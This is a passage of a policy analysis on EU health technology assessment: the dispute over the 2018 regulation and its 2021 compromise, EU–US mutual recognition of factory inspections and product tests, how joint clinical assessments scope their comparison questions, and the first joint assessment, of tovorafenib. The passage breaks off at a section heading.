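National parliaments can formally object that an EU proposal breaches subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The European Parliament's first-reading text lists four chambers that objected to the proposed regulation on health technology assessment: the German Bundestag, the French Senate, the Czech Chamber of Deputies and the Polish Sejm. The Bundestag's *Reasoned opinion within the meaning of Article 6 of Protocol No 2* came on 22 March 2018, and the Senate's followed on 3 April, according to the Senate's *Political opinion on the Proposal for a Regulation on health technology assessment*.

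The French Senate also objected to involving the European Medicines Agency, arguing that the agency exists to ensure that medicines are safe and of good quality and should not take part in assessments that serve national health policy. This objection looks weak. The proposal did provide for cooperation with the agency, mainly on timing and exchange of information, but it kept licensing and HTA separate and had national HTA bodies write the reports.

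The dispute over legal powers was more serious. Under the EU treaties, member states are responsible for organising and delivering healthcare. The Commission relied instead on the EU's power to harmonise national laws for the internal market, and argued that a clinical assessment could be separated from the decisions that follow it. The German and French governments rejected this argument and called the mandatory rules "a clear encroachment on the competences of member states", as Pink Sheet's *Breakthrough Agreement On EU HTA Regulation “Falls Short”* recounts. *Proposal for a regulation on health technology assessment in Europe* (Bonanno et al., 2019) also reports concerns about the legal basis and a single body managing the system.

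EUnetHTA's experience gives the governments a stronger case than the treaty argument alone. If agencies agree on only 59% of comparators, a ban on further clinical assessment could leave some of them without the comparison they need. It is also unclear how German assessors could have redone the polatuzumab safety analysis under Article 8, which would have let them give the joint findings less weight but not produce better ones. The Commission could reply that all states would have had a say in the report, and that common methods would have settled such disputes in advance. But those methods did not exist yet, so governments would have had to commit before they knew what they were accepting.

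### The 2021 compromise

The European Parliament supported mandatory use and adopted its position at first reading in February 2019. Negotiations between national governments in the Council of the EU took another two years. Many expected Germany to advance the talks when it took over the Council presidency in July 2020, but the pandemic hindered this, according to Health Action International (2020). In March 2021, the governments agreed on a common position that states would give the joint reports "due consideration" without being bound by them.

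Parliament and Council reached a deal on 21 June 2021, shortly before Portugal's Council presidency ended. According to a source close to the Council, keeping to the Council's position had been a priority for the governments. Parliament dropped its demand that states be required to use the joint assessments. In return, it got safeguards against states ignoring the reports. The main one, according to a summary on Parltrack, was a duty to attach each report to the national assessment and explain how it was used. Companies would also have to submit data for a joint assessment only once, at EU level.

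EUCOPE, an association of drug companies, complained that non-binding reports would not solve the main problem, duplication, and that small companies in particular would struggle with the extra work. This worry was reasonable, because states that went beyond the joint assessment could still ask for more information. But binding reports would have saved companies work only if the reports covered each state's question. Otherwise national authorities would have had to decide without the evidence they wanted, and some might have refused to pay for the drug.

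The final text appeared in December 2021, three years before the first joint assessments were due. To prepare for them, the Commission hired a Dutch-led group of HTA bodies, including the German and French ones, for a two-year project called EUnetHTA 21. The project was to work on the disputed questions of method, according to *Advancing cooperation in health technology assessment in Europe*. The agencies worked under a service contract, whereas the earlier joint actions had been funded by grants.

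## Recognition of factory inspections and product tests between the EU and the United States

When EU member states disagree about a medicine, the Commission can issue a binding decision. The EU and the US have no common regulator or court that could do this, and neither do most of the governments that now test AI models. The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* between the European Community and the United States (1998) had to work without one. Negotiators spent four years on it, and the results were much more modest than the "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere" that business leaders on both sides had lobbied for.

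### What the agreement promised

The agreement has a general framework and six annexes, which cover telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb each other's signals), electrical safety, recreational boats, medical devices, and good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for running a medicine factory.

For most of these products, a US body tests the product against EU rules and the EU accepts the result without repeating the test. European bodies do the same for exports to the US, using US rules. This is the third step on the ladder of reliance. Under Article 4, neither side accepts the other's rules as a substitute for its own unless an annex provides otherwise. Article 15 lets each side set its own level of protection and take unsafe products off the market.

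Accepting a foreign rule as equivalent goes further than accepting foreign inspections or tests. Australia and New Zealand do this for most goods, so a product that a company may legally sell in one country can be sold in the other even if it does not meet the second country's standards. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only one other such system, the EU's internal market. A separate EU–US agreement of 2004 allows 49 types of marine equipment approved on one side to be sold on the other without more tests, but neither side had to accept a different standard because both had already aligned their rules with those of the International Maritime Organisation.

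The 1998 agreement also favours whichever side has doubts about a testing body. Each side has one vote on the joint committee that runs the agreement, and decisions must be unanimous. If one side contests a body's competence and the committee cannot agree, that side can have the body suspended.

### Results by sector

Success on the US side depended on separate agencies: the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the Coast Guard, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

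| Annex | Main US regulator | Planned transition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | FCC | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | FCC | 24 months | In operation since December 2000 |
| Recreational boats | Coast Guard | 18 months | In operation from 2000 to 2006 |
| Electrical safety | OSHA | 24 months | Never in operation |
| Medical devices | FDA | 3 years | Defunct since 2003 |
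| Medicine factories | FDA | 3 years | Unused until its revision in 2017 |

Pelkmans and de Brito (2015) estimate in *Transatlantic MRAs* that the agreement worked for only about a fifth of export flows at the time.

Telecommunications was the easiest sector because equipment makers were already selling worldwide and increasingly followed international standards. By June 2001 the US had designated 23 testing bodies for telecommunications and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. The US and the UK copied the provisions of these two annexes into their own agreement to preserve them after Brexit, according to guidance from the US standards institute, NIST (2020). The success is smaller than it looks, however, because in 1998 the EU relaxed its rules to let makers of telecommunications equipment declare their own products compliant, which left American exporters with much less need for a designated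 body.

The boat annex shows how recognition can lapse without a dispute. American boat builders made little use of the annex because they had long-standing arrangements with European certifiers. The EU then added noise and exhaust emissions to its requirements, while the annex covered only safety. A US certificate therefore no longer covered all EU requirements, and the annex has not operated since 2006.

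### Why electrical safety and medical devices stalled

In the EU, a manufacturer can declare that its own low-voltage product is safe. In the US, OSHA requires a recognised laboratory to approve many electrical products used in workplaces. American exporters therefore already had easy access to Europe, so the annex mainly offered benefits to European exporters.

It also divided the checking of European laboratories awkwardly. European governments had to send OSHA a full assessment of each laboratory under OSHA's own procedures, but OSHA had to rely on those governments for the site visits. According to Correia de Brito and colleagues, who draw heavily on a 2002 study by Shaffer, the EU forwarded applications from 15 member states without much review, most of them in languages other than English. OSHA rejected a number of them over language or missing information. It also insisted on visiting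 laboratories itself, and in October 2000 it began asking for a fee. The European Commission considered this a breach of the agreement. The agreement's text supports the Commission on the site visits, but OSHA had good reason to send back incomplete applications.

Negotiators had tried to prevent this kind of deadlock by linking the annexes. The two telecommunications-related annexes were supposed to start only once a representative number of bodies had been accepted under the electrical one. Both started in December 2000 anyway, which removed any pressure the link had put on OSHA.

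The Commission later asked OSHA to accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity, arguing that the laboratory requirement was a barrier to trade. OSHA refused in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010). The requirement still covered 37 product categories when Orgalim (2023), a European industry association, called for a new agreement on machinery and electrical equipment.

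The medical device annex required more of the FDA. European certification bodies, many of them private companies, were to evaluate devices against US law in the agency's place. TACD, a transatlantic coalition of consumer groups, called this unacceptable in its *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001) because it moved a public duty to private bodies in another country. The two sides extended the transition by two years but never finished the joint training and trial reviews that were meant to build confidence. An FDA official told Shaffer that the agency would not compromise its health mission for the sake of the trade balance. The FDA also complained that it had received too little money for the extra work.

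Pelkmans and de Brito conclude that the two sides' regulatory systems were too different in these sectors. That is probably part of the explanation, but European laboratories were going to test against US rules, so the rules did not have to converge. Who had to do the work and take the blame seems at least as important. Trade officials put the package together, and the EU added sectors to it in 1995 to balance the expected gains. OSHA and the FDA then had to vet dozens of foreign bodies, and they would have been blamed for an electrocution or a faulty implant. The FCC risked less blame over a badly tested telephone.

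### Medicine factories: the second attempt

Regulators inspect medicine factories because testing samples of the finished drug can miss contamination or a badly controlled process. Unlike the annexes on product tests, the 1998 annex on these inspections called for each authority to inspect factories on its own territory under its own procedures. Its reports had to give the other side enough information to judge whether a factory met that side's law. Each side therefore needed confidence in the other's whole inspection system, including its legal powers, staff and safeguards against conflicts of interest.

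The two sides had three years to establish that their systems were equivalent, and they failed. They had not even agreed on a definition of good manufacturing practice. The annex contains two, with a note that the parties will revisit them. The FDA wanted to examine every member state's law and practice, and to train and inspect jointly with its officials. Correia de Brito and colleagues interpret this as a lack of the basic trust that mutual recognition needs, which is the assumption that other countries also care about their patients' safety. Later events suggest otherwise, because recognition began only after the FDA had done roughly the checks it had originally asked for.

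In September 2014 the EU invited the FDA to observe its internal audits, in which the EU checks that national inspectorates work to the same standard. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes how the agency assessed each country:

1. FDA staff observed the EU's audit of the national inspectorate. The auditors used 78 indicators, based on those of an international inspection scheme to which the FDA also belongs, and accompanied the inspectors into factories.
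2. The FDA then made its own assessment. It read the country's manufacturing law and conflict-of-interest policies, samples of inspection reports, inspectors' training records, the list of factories and the operating procedures.
3. If the results were good enough, it declared the authority "capable". A capable authority has the legal powers, resources and trained inspectors to find dangerous practices and act on them, but its procedures need not be identical to the FDA's.

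The EU and the United States announced a revised annex in March 2017. The EU finished its own assessment of the FDA in the middle of that year, and the annex took effect on 1 November. The FDA at first recognised seven of today's 27 member states, including France, Italy and Spain. It added Germany in June 2019 and Slovakia, the last, on 11 July 2019, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026). Recognition was extended to inspections of veterinary medicine factories from 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the authorities responsible for those inspections in May 2026.

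Little of the basic design was new. The 1998 annex also provided for joint inspections, did not require identical procedures, and allowed recognition limited to certain products. But the FDA could now build on an existing audit programme instead of starting from scratch in each country. A 2012 US law also let it share inspection reports containing trade secrets with foreign governments without first asking the company, provided those governments could protect the secrets.

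The FDA also had more to gain. In the 1990s, recognition had looked like extra work that benefited exporters. By 2017, the agency wanted to move inspectors from European factories with good records to riskier ones elsewhere, and recognition helped it do so. This added incentive may have made the biggest difference, although the sequence of events alone doesn't prove it.

### What each side can still refuse

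The FDA recognises inspectorates in all 27 EU states but does not accept every inspection. *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the FDA's list of recognised authorities, limits Slovakia's human-medicine inspectorate to plants dedicated to a single chemically synthesised ingredient for medicines taken by mouth. Malta's recognition excludes sterile drugs, biological products and highly potent drugs. For every country, the working scope still excludes human vaccines, medicines made from blood plasma, and gene and cell therapies.

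The FDA's findings of capability also apply only to routine surveillance inspections. Before it approves a new drug, the FDA may want to know whether a factory can make the product as the company's application describes, and whether the data in the application are authentic. A routine inspection may not have checked either point. The FDA can use a partner's report to decide whether it needs to inspect the factory itself, but it does not accept the report in place of its own pre-approval inspection.

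Both sides can still inspect any factory at any time, although they expect to do so only in exceptional cases. They can also respond differently to the same findings. A European statement of non-compliance bars the factory's products from the EU market, whereas an FDA warning letter is only advisory. The inspection report is thus a shared assessment, but each authority does its own appraisal.

### How many inspections it has avoided

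The FDA said it had cut its routine surveillance inspections in the EU by 25% in 2019 because of the agreement, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. It reviewed 109 inspections by EU authorities that financial year. The agreement also helped during the pandemic. After pausing most foreign inspections in March 2020, the FDA made only three in the rest of the 2020 financial year and used reports from European regulators as one substitute, according to HSToday.

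Later figures are harder to interpret. The FDA counted 144 partner inspections in the 2022 financial year, according to FDA Law Blog's *OPQ’s State of Pharmaceutical Quality Report Is a Data Bonanza* (2024), and 187 in 2023. For 2025, the FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* gives only 61, while its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments* gives 392 routine inspections, 368 of them in the EU. This second report, to Congress, also covers animal medicines and some additional biological products, but these seem unlikely to explain a more than sixfold difference. The lower figure may include only inspections whose outcome the FDA graded.

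If the higher figure is right, recognised authorities now do most routine inspections of European factories. The FDA made 199 routine inspections in the EU that year, including some of medical device factories, which the agreement does not cover. Partners would then have done at least 368 of 567 routine drug inspections there, or 65%.

These counts don't show how many inspections the FDA avoided, because without the agreement it might not have visited some of the factories its partners inspected. The trade site GMP Compliance's *More FDA Inspections again* reports that FDA inspections in the EU rose in 2023, and that about three-quarters of them were of a kind the agreement covers. Some of that rise probably came from a pandemic backlog, but the figures suggest that much duplication remains.

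The savings on product testing are clearer. Since 11 July 2019, when the FDA recognised the last member state, European importers have not had to retest each batch of human medicines made and tested in the US. Regulators have also begun to go beyond the original arrangement. Since October 2025, EU authorities have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in third countries, and the FDA has begun to use its partners' inspections there too.

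### Accredited laboratories

The FDA spent nearly five years assessing the EU's inspectorates. No regulator could do that for every foreign laboratory that tests phones or toys, so regulators usually rely on accreditation. An accreditation body checks whether a laboratory has competent staff, calibrated equipment, sound methods and proper records, normally using the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. The body also specifies which tests the accreditation covers. Laboratories often also have to measure identical samples so that the accreditor can compare their results.

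Accreditation bodies then evaluate each other. Those that pass can join an arrangement set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC), in which they agree to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. A regulator in one country can therefore have some confidence in a laboratory in another without visiting it. But ILAC's members cannot bind governments, so a regulator may still reject an accredited laboratory's results.

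The 1998 agreement builds on this system and refers to the then-current international standards for testing bodies. Under NIST's criteria for electromagnetic compatibility, an American body could use its accreditation certificate to prove general competence, but had to show separately that it knew the EU's technical requirements and how European authorities interpreted them.

NIST needed that second condition because accreditation certifies that a laboratory can do a test properly, not that the test covers what the regulator requires. For example, US rules on electromagnetic compatibility mainly limit the interference a device emits, while EU rules also require the device to withstand interference from others. Even an excellent laboratory that tested only for the US rules would not establish whether the device meets that additional EU requirement. Similarly, an accredited AI evaluator could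 run a test well and still miss the risk that a particular government is worried about.

According to the German electrical industry's association (ZVEI, 2023), even laboratories recognised by the same regulator, OSHA, sometimes reject each other's certificates for components, and manufacturers must then have the parts retested.

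## How an EU joint clinical assessment works

In an EU joint clinical assessment, member states list the questions they need answered before anyone reviews the evidence. Without this step, even an excellent laboratory might not test what a regulator needs to know. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) sets out who must do what, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1381* (2024) adds detailed steps, deadlines and templates for medicines.

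### Which products the system covers

The system started with two groups of medicines and expands in stages.

| From | Products |
|---|---|
| 12 January 2025 | Cancer medicines with a new active substance, and advanced therapies (gene, cell and tissue treatments) |
| 2026 | High-risk medical devices and diagnostic tests that the Commission selects |
| 13 January 2028 | Orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases |
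| 13 January 2030 | Other new medicines that go through the EU's centralised licensing procedure |

For medicines, the relevant date is when the company applies to the European Medicines Agency for a licence. Once a medicine has a published joint report, any extension to a new use also needs a joint assessment. The Commission can also make a medicine subject to joint assessment early, for example in a public health emergency.

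Devices came later because the Commission adopted their procedure only on 17 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission adopts detailed rules for joint clinical assessments of medical devices*. The Commission must select devices for assessment at least every two years. The selection criteria include unmet medical need, importance across borders and whether the device uses AI software.

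### Who does the work

The member states run the system through a Coordination Group, in which each has one vote. The Commission acts as its secretariat but has no vote on joint assessments and does not comment on their content. A subgroup of national HTA bodies oversees each assessment and appoints an assessor and a co-assessor from different member states. *HTA Regulation* (Spony, 2026), a slide presentation by a Commission official, reports that by February 2026, 13 assessments were under way and 15 countries were serving as assessor or co-assessor. The first completed assessment was of tovorafenib, a drug for a childhood brain tumour.

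Companies can ask the Coordination Group for advice, called a joint scientific consultation, while they are planning their trials. The advice could help a company choose comparators that many states want, but it binds neither side. The people who gave it normally cannot assess the same product later. The group had started only seven consultations by February 2026, so most companies probably design their trials without one.

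### Collecting the questions

The subgroup prepares the assessment scope, the consolidated list of PICOs, alongside the licensing review:

1. When the company applies for a licence, it also sends the Commission its proposed summary of product characteristics and an overview of its clinical evidence.
2. The assessor and co-assessor draft a set of PICOs. They may consult patients and clinicians at this stage.
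3. The member states receive the draft as a survey, consult at home and reply with the questions they need answered.
4. The assessors merge the replies into one proposal, on which patients and clinicians can comment.
5. The subgroup settles the scope, at the latest ten days after the European Medicines Agency's committee adopts its list of questions about the medicine. In an accelerated review, or for a new use of an existing medicine, it has 75 days from the date on which the agency validates the application.
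6. The Commission sends the scope to the company, which can ask for a meeting with the subgroup to have it explained.

The assessors must pursue two conflicting aims. The scope must be "inclusive and reflect Member States' needs", but the preamble to the implementing regulation also calls for the "lowest possible number" of PICOs.

### How comparators multiply the questions

A PICO has one population, one intervention and one comparator, but it can list many outcomes. The number of PICOs therefore increases with extra populations and comparators but not with extra outcomes.

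Suppose a company has a new lung cancer drug, X, and has tested it against treatment B in all types of patient. European doctors also use an older treatment, A, and a third, C, that works mainly in patients whose tumours carry a certain marker. Four states reply to the survey, each following its own rule for choosing comparators.

| State | Its rule | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The most cost-effective existing treatment | X against A, all patients |
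| 2 | The treatment X would probably replace | X against B, all patients |
| 3 | Every commonly used treatment | X against A and X against B, all patients |
| 4 | A suitable comparator for each patient group | X against C in patients with the marker, X against B in the rest |

These six requests contain only four different PICOs, because state 3 repeats the questions of states 1 and 2. The assessors may be able to remove one more, because subgroup analyses within a PICO do not count as new PICOs, as Eberle and colleagues note. If state 4 accepts the results for patients without the marker as a subgroup of the comparison with B, three PICOs remain. A fifth state that uses C for everyone would bring the total back to four. With $p$ populations and $c$ comparators, there can be up to $p \times c$ PICOs, so three of each could produce nine.

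The company's trial directly answers only the comparison with B. To compare X with A, analysts would need another trial that compared A with B. They can then subtract one effect from the other on the logarithmic scale, but the uncertainties add up:

$$\log \text{HR}_{XA} = \log \text{HR}_{XB} - \log \text{HR}_{AB}, \qquad \text{SE}_{XA}^2 = \text{SE}_{XB}^2 + \text{SE}_{AB}^2$$

Here HR is the hazard ratio and SE is the standard error of its logarithm. Say X had a hazard ratio for death of 0.70 against B, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.89. The older trial found A and B equally good, with a hazard ratio of 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34). The indirect estimate for X against A is also 0.70, but its interval runs from 0.48 to 1.02, so State 1 cannot rule out that X is no better than A. Even this result assumes that the two trials enrolled similar patients.

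### What the simulations found

Before the system started, drug companies tried to predict how many PICOs they would face. EFPIA's *EU HTA Regulation for oncology medicines* (2024) describes a simulation based on three cancer treatments already on the market and the likely requests of seven countries. It produced 16, 22 and 57 PICOs for the three treatments. When the analysts removed comparators that only one country wanted, the numbers fell to 7, 6 and 23. EFPIA acknowledges that this overstates how far consolidation can go. If only one of the seven countries wants a comparator, others among the EU's 27 members may well want it too.

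D’Oca, Darquennes and colleagues (2025), in *European Joint Clinical Assessment PICO Scoping Process*, reviewed 35 such exercises, which covered seven countries and produced eight consolidated PICOs on average. They also ran a simulation for a first treatment for lung cancer that has spread. All of them work for the drug company MSD, and they asked its national offices to predict what the authorities in 25 countries would request. These predictions produced 67 PICOs. Most of the increase came from splitting patients by tumour type and by cut-offs for PD-L1, a protein that helps predict who will benefit from certain cancer drugs.

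The figure of 67 is probably too high for a real assessment, because company staff preparing for a survey have good reason to include every question an authority might ask. D'Oca and colleagues also doubt that official assessors would keep them all. The average of eight, however, is probably too low for complex diseases, because it comes from exercises with few countries.

The Coordination Group's own exercises are better evidence, since national HTA bodies supplied the answers. The Group published six in February 2025, three of them on medicines. The exercise for durvalumab, a treatment for advanced liver cancer, produced 13 PICOs. According to *Challenges in PICO Definition for HTDs*, four covered all patients for whom the company sought a licence, and the other nine covered narrower groups.

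In *A RANDOMISED TRIAL IS NOT ENOUGH*, Jedidi, Matjaszek and colleagues checked how many of the 13 PICOs the evidence could answer. A large randomised trial of durvalumab directly answered two, but it included only patients whose liver still worked fairly well and who could not have treatment aimed directly at the tumour (local treatment). Indirect comparisons might have answered some of the others, because two further trials had also used one of its comparators, sorafenib. There was no usable evidence for patients who had poor liver function or could still have local treatment.

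### The dispute over consolidation

Companies complain that they cannot see how assessors turn dozens of requests into a final list. EFPIA's *From guidance to implementation* calls both the drafting of the first PICOs and their later merging opaque, and asks for routine consultation with the company during drafting. Citeline's *PICO Exercises* also found that the official exercises did not show how consolidation would work. MSD's researchers want published criteria, including whether a minimum number of countries must request a PICO.

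The official guidance only partly answers the question. It says that assessors might contact a state to discuss consolidation, especially if no other state has made the same request, so a lone request is not automatically excluded. EUnetHTA 21's *Merged comment form D4.2* (2022) explains why the agencies preparing the system did not want a routine meeting with the company after consolidation. Each state would have had to hear what the company had said and then report whether its national PICO had changed, and the agencies had neither the time nor the staff for this. After a public consultation, the Commission later conceded more time for companies to prepare their dossiers and the right to request a meeting about the scope, according to Citeline's *‘Pivotal’ Regulation On EU Joint Clinical Assessments Extends Dossier Deadlines*. But this meeting takes place after the subgroup has settled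 the scope, so it can do little more than clear up misunderstandings.

Requiring a minimum number of countries to ask a question before it enters the scope would save less work than the simulations suggest. A state whose question is left out can still ask the company for the analysis when it does its own HTA, so some of the work would move to the national level. Jedidi and colleagues, most of whom work for a consultancy, propose screening PICOs for available evidence before the scope is final. This would spare companies analyses for which there is no evidence, but it would also let them influence the questions by choosing which trials to run. The guidance bases PICOs on what each state needs to decide, whether or not the evidence exists. This seems better, since a state that treats patients with poor liver function needs to know that no one has tested the drug in them.

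The complaint about transparency is stronger. Assessors could briefly explain each merger without changing whose questions count, and companies that understood the reasoning could prepare better.

### The company's dossier

The company must submit a dossier that covers the scope, with separate results for each PICO. The dossier must include published and unpublished studies, and its literature searches may be no more than three months old. The company must also supply the study reports and analysis plans so that the assessors can check its figures. If it has no results for a PICO, it must say so and explain why.

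| Step | Standard deadline | Accelerated review or new use |
|---|---|---|
| Company submits the dossier | 100 days | 60 days |
| Commission checks that it is complete | 15 working days | 10 working days |
| Company supplies missing material | 15 days (7 if minor) | 10 days (7 if minor) |
| Company checks the draft report for errors | 7 days | 5 days |

The Commission can extend the first deadline in justified cases, but the dossier must arrive at least 45 days before the planned date of the licensing committee's opinion. A hundred days is little time to prepare a set of indirect comparisons, so companies have to start before they know the scope, which is why they invest in simulations.

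The time can shrink further if the proposed use of the medicine changes during the licensing review. The subgroup then decides whether the assessment needs a new scope. If it does, the company has between 7 and 30 days to update its dossier.

If the dossier is still late or incomplete after a second request, the Coordination Group stops the assessment and the Commission publishes the reasons. States may then ask the company for the evidence themselves, so it could again face many separate requests. If a state obtains the missing material and shares it, the group can restart the assessment within six months of the original deadline.

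### Drafting, checking and endorsement

The assessor drafts the report with the co-assessor's help. They work mainly from the dossier, though they can ask the company for more analyses and consult sources such as patient registries. They do not repeat any trials. The other members of the subgroup comment on the draft first. After a revision, the draft goes to patients, clinicians and the company.

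The company may point out only "purely technical or factual inaccuracies" and information it considers confidential. It could correct a wrong patient count, for example, but could not argue that the assessors were too sceptical of an indirect comparison. This limits lobbying over the findings, but it also means the assessors may not hear about a mistake in their reasoning from the people who know the data best.

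The subgroup must finish its draft by the day the Commission licenses the medicine. The Coordination Group then has 30 days from the licence to endorse the report. If the company withdraws its application or the licensing review ends in a refusal, the assessment stops.

The Coordination Group can make most decisions by simple majority if it cannot reach a consensus. In 2018 the Commission proposed the same rule for joint reports, but the final law does not include it. If members still disagree, the report includes the dissenting scientific opinions and their grounds, and then counts as endorsed. This prevents a state from blocking a report and the majority from leaving out a well-founded objection. Under the law's preamble, dissents need full scientific justification and are exceptional, because a report with many of them would leave each authority to settle the disputes itself.

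The Commission has ten working days to check whether the group followed the procedure. It can send a report back for procedural reasons but cannot change the findings. It then publishes the report, a summary and the dossier without confidential material. If a corrected report still breaks the rules, the Commission does not publish it in full but makes it available to member states on a secure site.

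### The rule against value judgements

Article 9 bars joint reports from including "any value judgement or conclusions on the overall clinical added value" of the product. A report may describe only the product's relative effects on the outcomes in the scope and "the degree of certainty of the relative effects". The preamble also bars reports from taking a position on which patients should receive the product or when in their treatment. It bases the rule on the member states' treaty responsibility for healthcare.

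The breast cancer drug trastuzumab deruxtecan came too early for a joint assessment, but it can illustrate the rule.

| Assessors may write | Assessors may not write |
|---|---|
| Patients on the drug survived 6.1 months longer (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.86) | The survival gain is considerable |
| Side effects of a given kind were more or less common than on chemotherapy | The longer survival outweighs the side effects |
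| The trial compared the drug with a mix of chemotherapies, which limits what it can show about any one of them | Doctors should use the drug before a particular chemotherapy |

The statements about certainty are the hardest to keep neutral. Suppose a trial measures 20 independent outcomes and the drug affects none of them. If analysts test each at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is

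$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Some authorities disregard such extra tests, while others give them some weight. The European Commission's *Health technology assessment two new guidance documents published* (2024) describes guidance on how assessors should report these tests so that each state can reach its own conclusion.

Authorities also differ on evidence from studies that did not assign patients to treatments at random. Sarri, Vinals and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping methods gaps between EU joint clinical assessments*, found that Germany's IQWiG sets stricter conditions for such evidence than the French, Dutch and Spanish agencies, which are more willing to accept it where randomised trials are difficult, as in rare diseases. A joint report could therefore contain a result that France uses and Germany sets aside. The report would still save both countries the work of finding and describing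 the evidence, but each would have to judge for itself whether the evidence is good enough.

### What member states must do and may still do

When a state carries out a national HTA of a product that has a joint report, it must:

- give the report due consideration, the non-binding duty on which Parliament and Council compromised in 2021
- attach the report and the company's dossier to its own assessment
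- not ask the company for anything it has already submitted at EU level
- share any evidence it receives from the company that belonged in the joint dossier
- tell the Coordination Group, within 30 days of finishing, how it used the report

The ban on repeated requests has limits. A state may ask for clarification of material the company has already submitted, and it may request data again for programmes that give patients early access to a medicine before it is licensed. It may also finish its own assessment without waiting for a late joint report.

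States keep all decisions on added value, price and reimbursement, and they can do economic and ethical assessments at any time. They can also add their own clinical analyses, with other patient groups, comparators or outcomes, or with a different method if their national process requires it, and can ask the company for new data to do so. This is a large exception because the final law lets a state redo a contested analysis by its own method, whereas the 2018 proposal would have banned separate clinical assessments. How much work the joint reports save will therefore depend on how many states do their own analyses.

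The Dutch HTA body, Zorginstituut Nederland, planned to use the joint report as the starting point for its own clinical assessment. According to Willemsen and colleagues, it will select the evidence relevant to Dutch practice and add its own conclusion on therapeutic value. It will still ask companies for an economic analysis and an estimate of the effect on the health budget. The biggest change for the agency may be that it now has to define its PICO during the licensing review, before it knows when, or whether, the company will apply for reimbursement in the Netherlands. It used to do this when the company applied, sometimes years after the medicine got its licence.

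## The first joint clinical assessment and what national authorities did with it

The first medicine to go through the whole procedure was tovorafenib (Ojemda), which Ipsen sells to treat children with low-grade glioma, a slow-growing brain tumour. Most of these children survive for at least ten years, but about half relapse within five, and both the tumour and its treatment can damage their sight, movement and thinking. Tovorafenib blocks proteins that drive the tumour's growth when the BRAF gene has certain defects. Its EU licence, dated 20 April 2026, covers patients from six months of age whose tumour has such a defect and has progressed after at least one earlier drug treatment. The licence is conditional. EMA, the EU's medicines agency, accepted less complete data than usual because the drug addresses an unmet need, and Ipsen still has to submit the results of a trial against chemotherapy.

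Ireland's National Centre for Pharmacoeconomics (NCPE) was the assessor and Germany's IQWiG the co-assessor, according to NCPE's *Major milestone under the EU HTA Regulation* (2026). The Coordination Group of member states endorsed their report on 30 April. The European Commission finished its procedural check on 19 May and published the report on 9 June, according to its *Joint Clinical Assessment report on tovorafenib (Ojemda)* (2026).

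### Eight questions

The Croatian Institute of Public Health (Hrvatski zavod za javno zdravstvo) has translated the report's official summary as *Prijevod sažetka izvješća o Zajedničkoj kliničkoj procjeni zemalja članica Europske unije* (2026). The summary lists eight PICOs for three groups of patients.

| PICO | Patients | Tovorafenib compared with | Comparative result in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
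| 1 | All | Doctor's choice of six options: three chemotherapies, dabrafenib with trametinib, everolimus, or bevacizumab with chemotherapy | No |
| 2 | All | Doctor's choice of the first four of these | No |
| 3 | All | Carboplatin with vincristine | No |
| 4 | All | Vinblastine | No |
| 5 | BRAF V600E mutation, over one year old | Dabrafenib with trametinib | Yes |
| 6 | BRAF V600E mutation, over one year old | Doctor's choice of two chemotherapies | No |
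| 7 | Other BRAF defects | Trametinib | No |
| 8 | Other BRAF defects | Doctor's choice of two chemotherapies | No |

Eight is also the average in the drug companies' earlier exercises, and is far below the 67 that staff at the drug company MSD predicted for a lung cancer treatment. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a rare childhood tumour has fewer competing treatments than lung cancer. But nothing in the tovorafenib scope suggests that assessors let the list grow as MSD's staff expected.

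The list could have been shorter still, because PICOs 1 and 2 differ only in everolimus and bevacizumab, and everolimus is an option only for patients with one type of tumour linked to tuberous sclerosis, a genetic disease. The split by mutation is easier to defend. Dabrafenib with trametinib is a standard treatment for tumours with the V600E mutation, so doctors choose between different drugs in the two groups. OHE's *What the first EU JCA reveals about assessing precision oncology* points out that each such group needs its own PICOs and comparative evidence, which is hard to collect when the whole disease is rare.

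The states also asked for many outcomes, including survival, tumour response, quality of life, seizures and loss of vision. One request was to measure fatigue with a questionnaire whose results can be converted into QALY weights, unless another questionnaire already covered fatigue. Joint reports contain no economic analysis, so at least one state was probably using the joint scope to get data for its own cost-effectiveness calculation.

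### Why seven went unanswered

Every patient in the main trial, FIREFLY-1, received tovorafenib, so there was no control group. For six of the PICOs, the company either told the assessors it had no comparative data or submitted none. For PICO 7, it submitted a comparison with trametinib, but the assessors left it out because they had too little information to judge the trametinib study.

The company also submitted the FIREFLY-1 results on their own for several PICOs. According to Becaris Publishing, the assessors excluded these wherever there was no comparator, reasoning that such results do not inform relative effectiveness or safety. The exclusion follows from the EU regulation, which limits joint reports to relative effects. As a result, the report left out much of what doctors know about the drug, including most of the evidence the medicines agency had relied on to license it.

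The seven gaps are still useful to national authorities. An authority that wants to know whether tovorafenib works better than vinblastine now knows that the company has no data comparing them, and does not need to search for any. But it must still make a decision, and may want the single-arm results to do so.

### The one comparison

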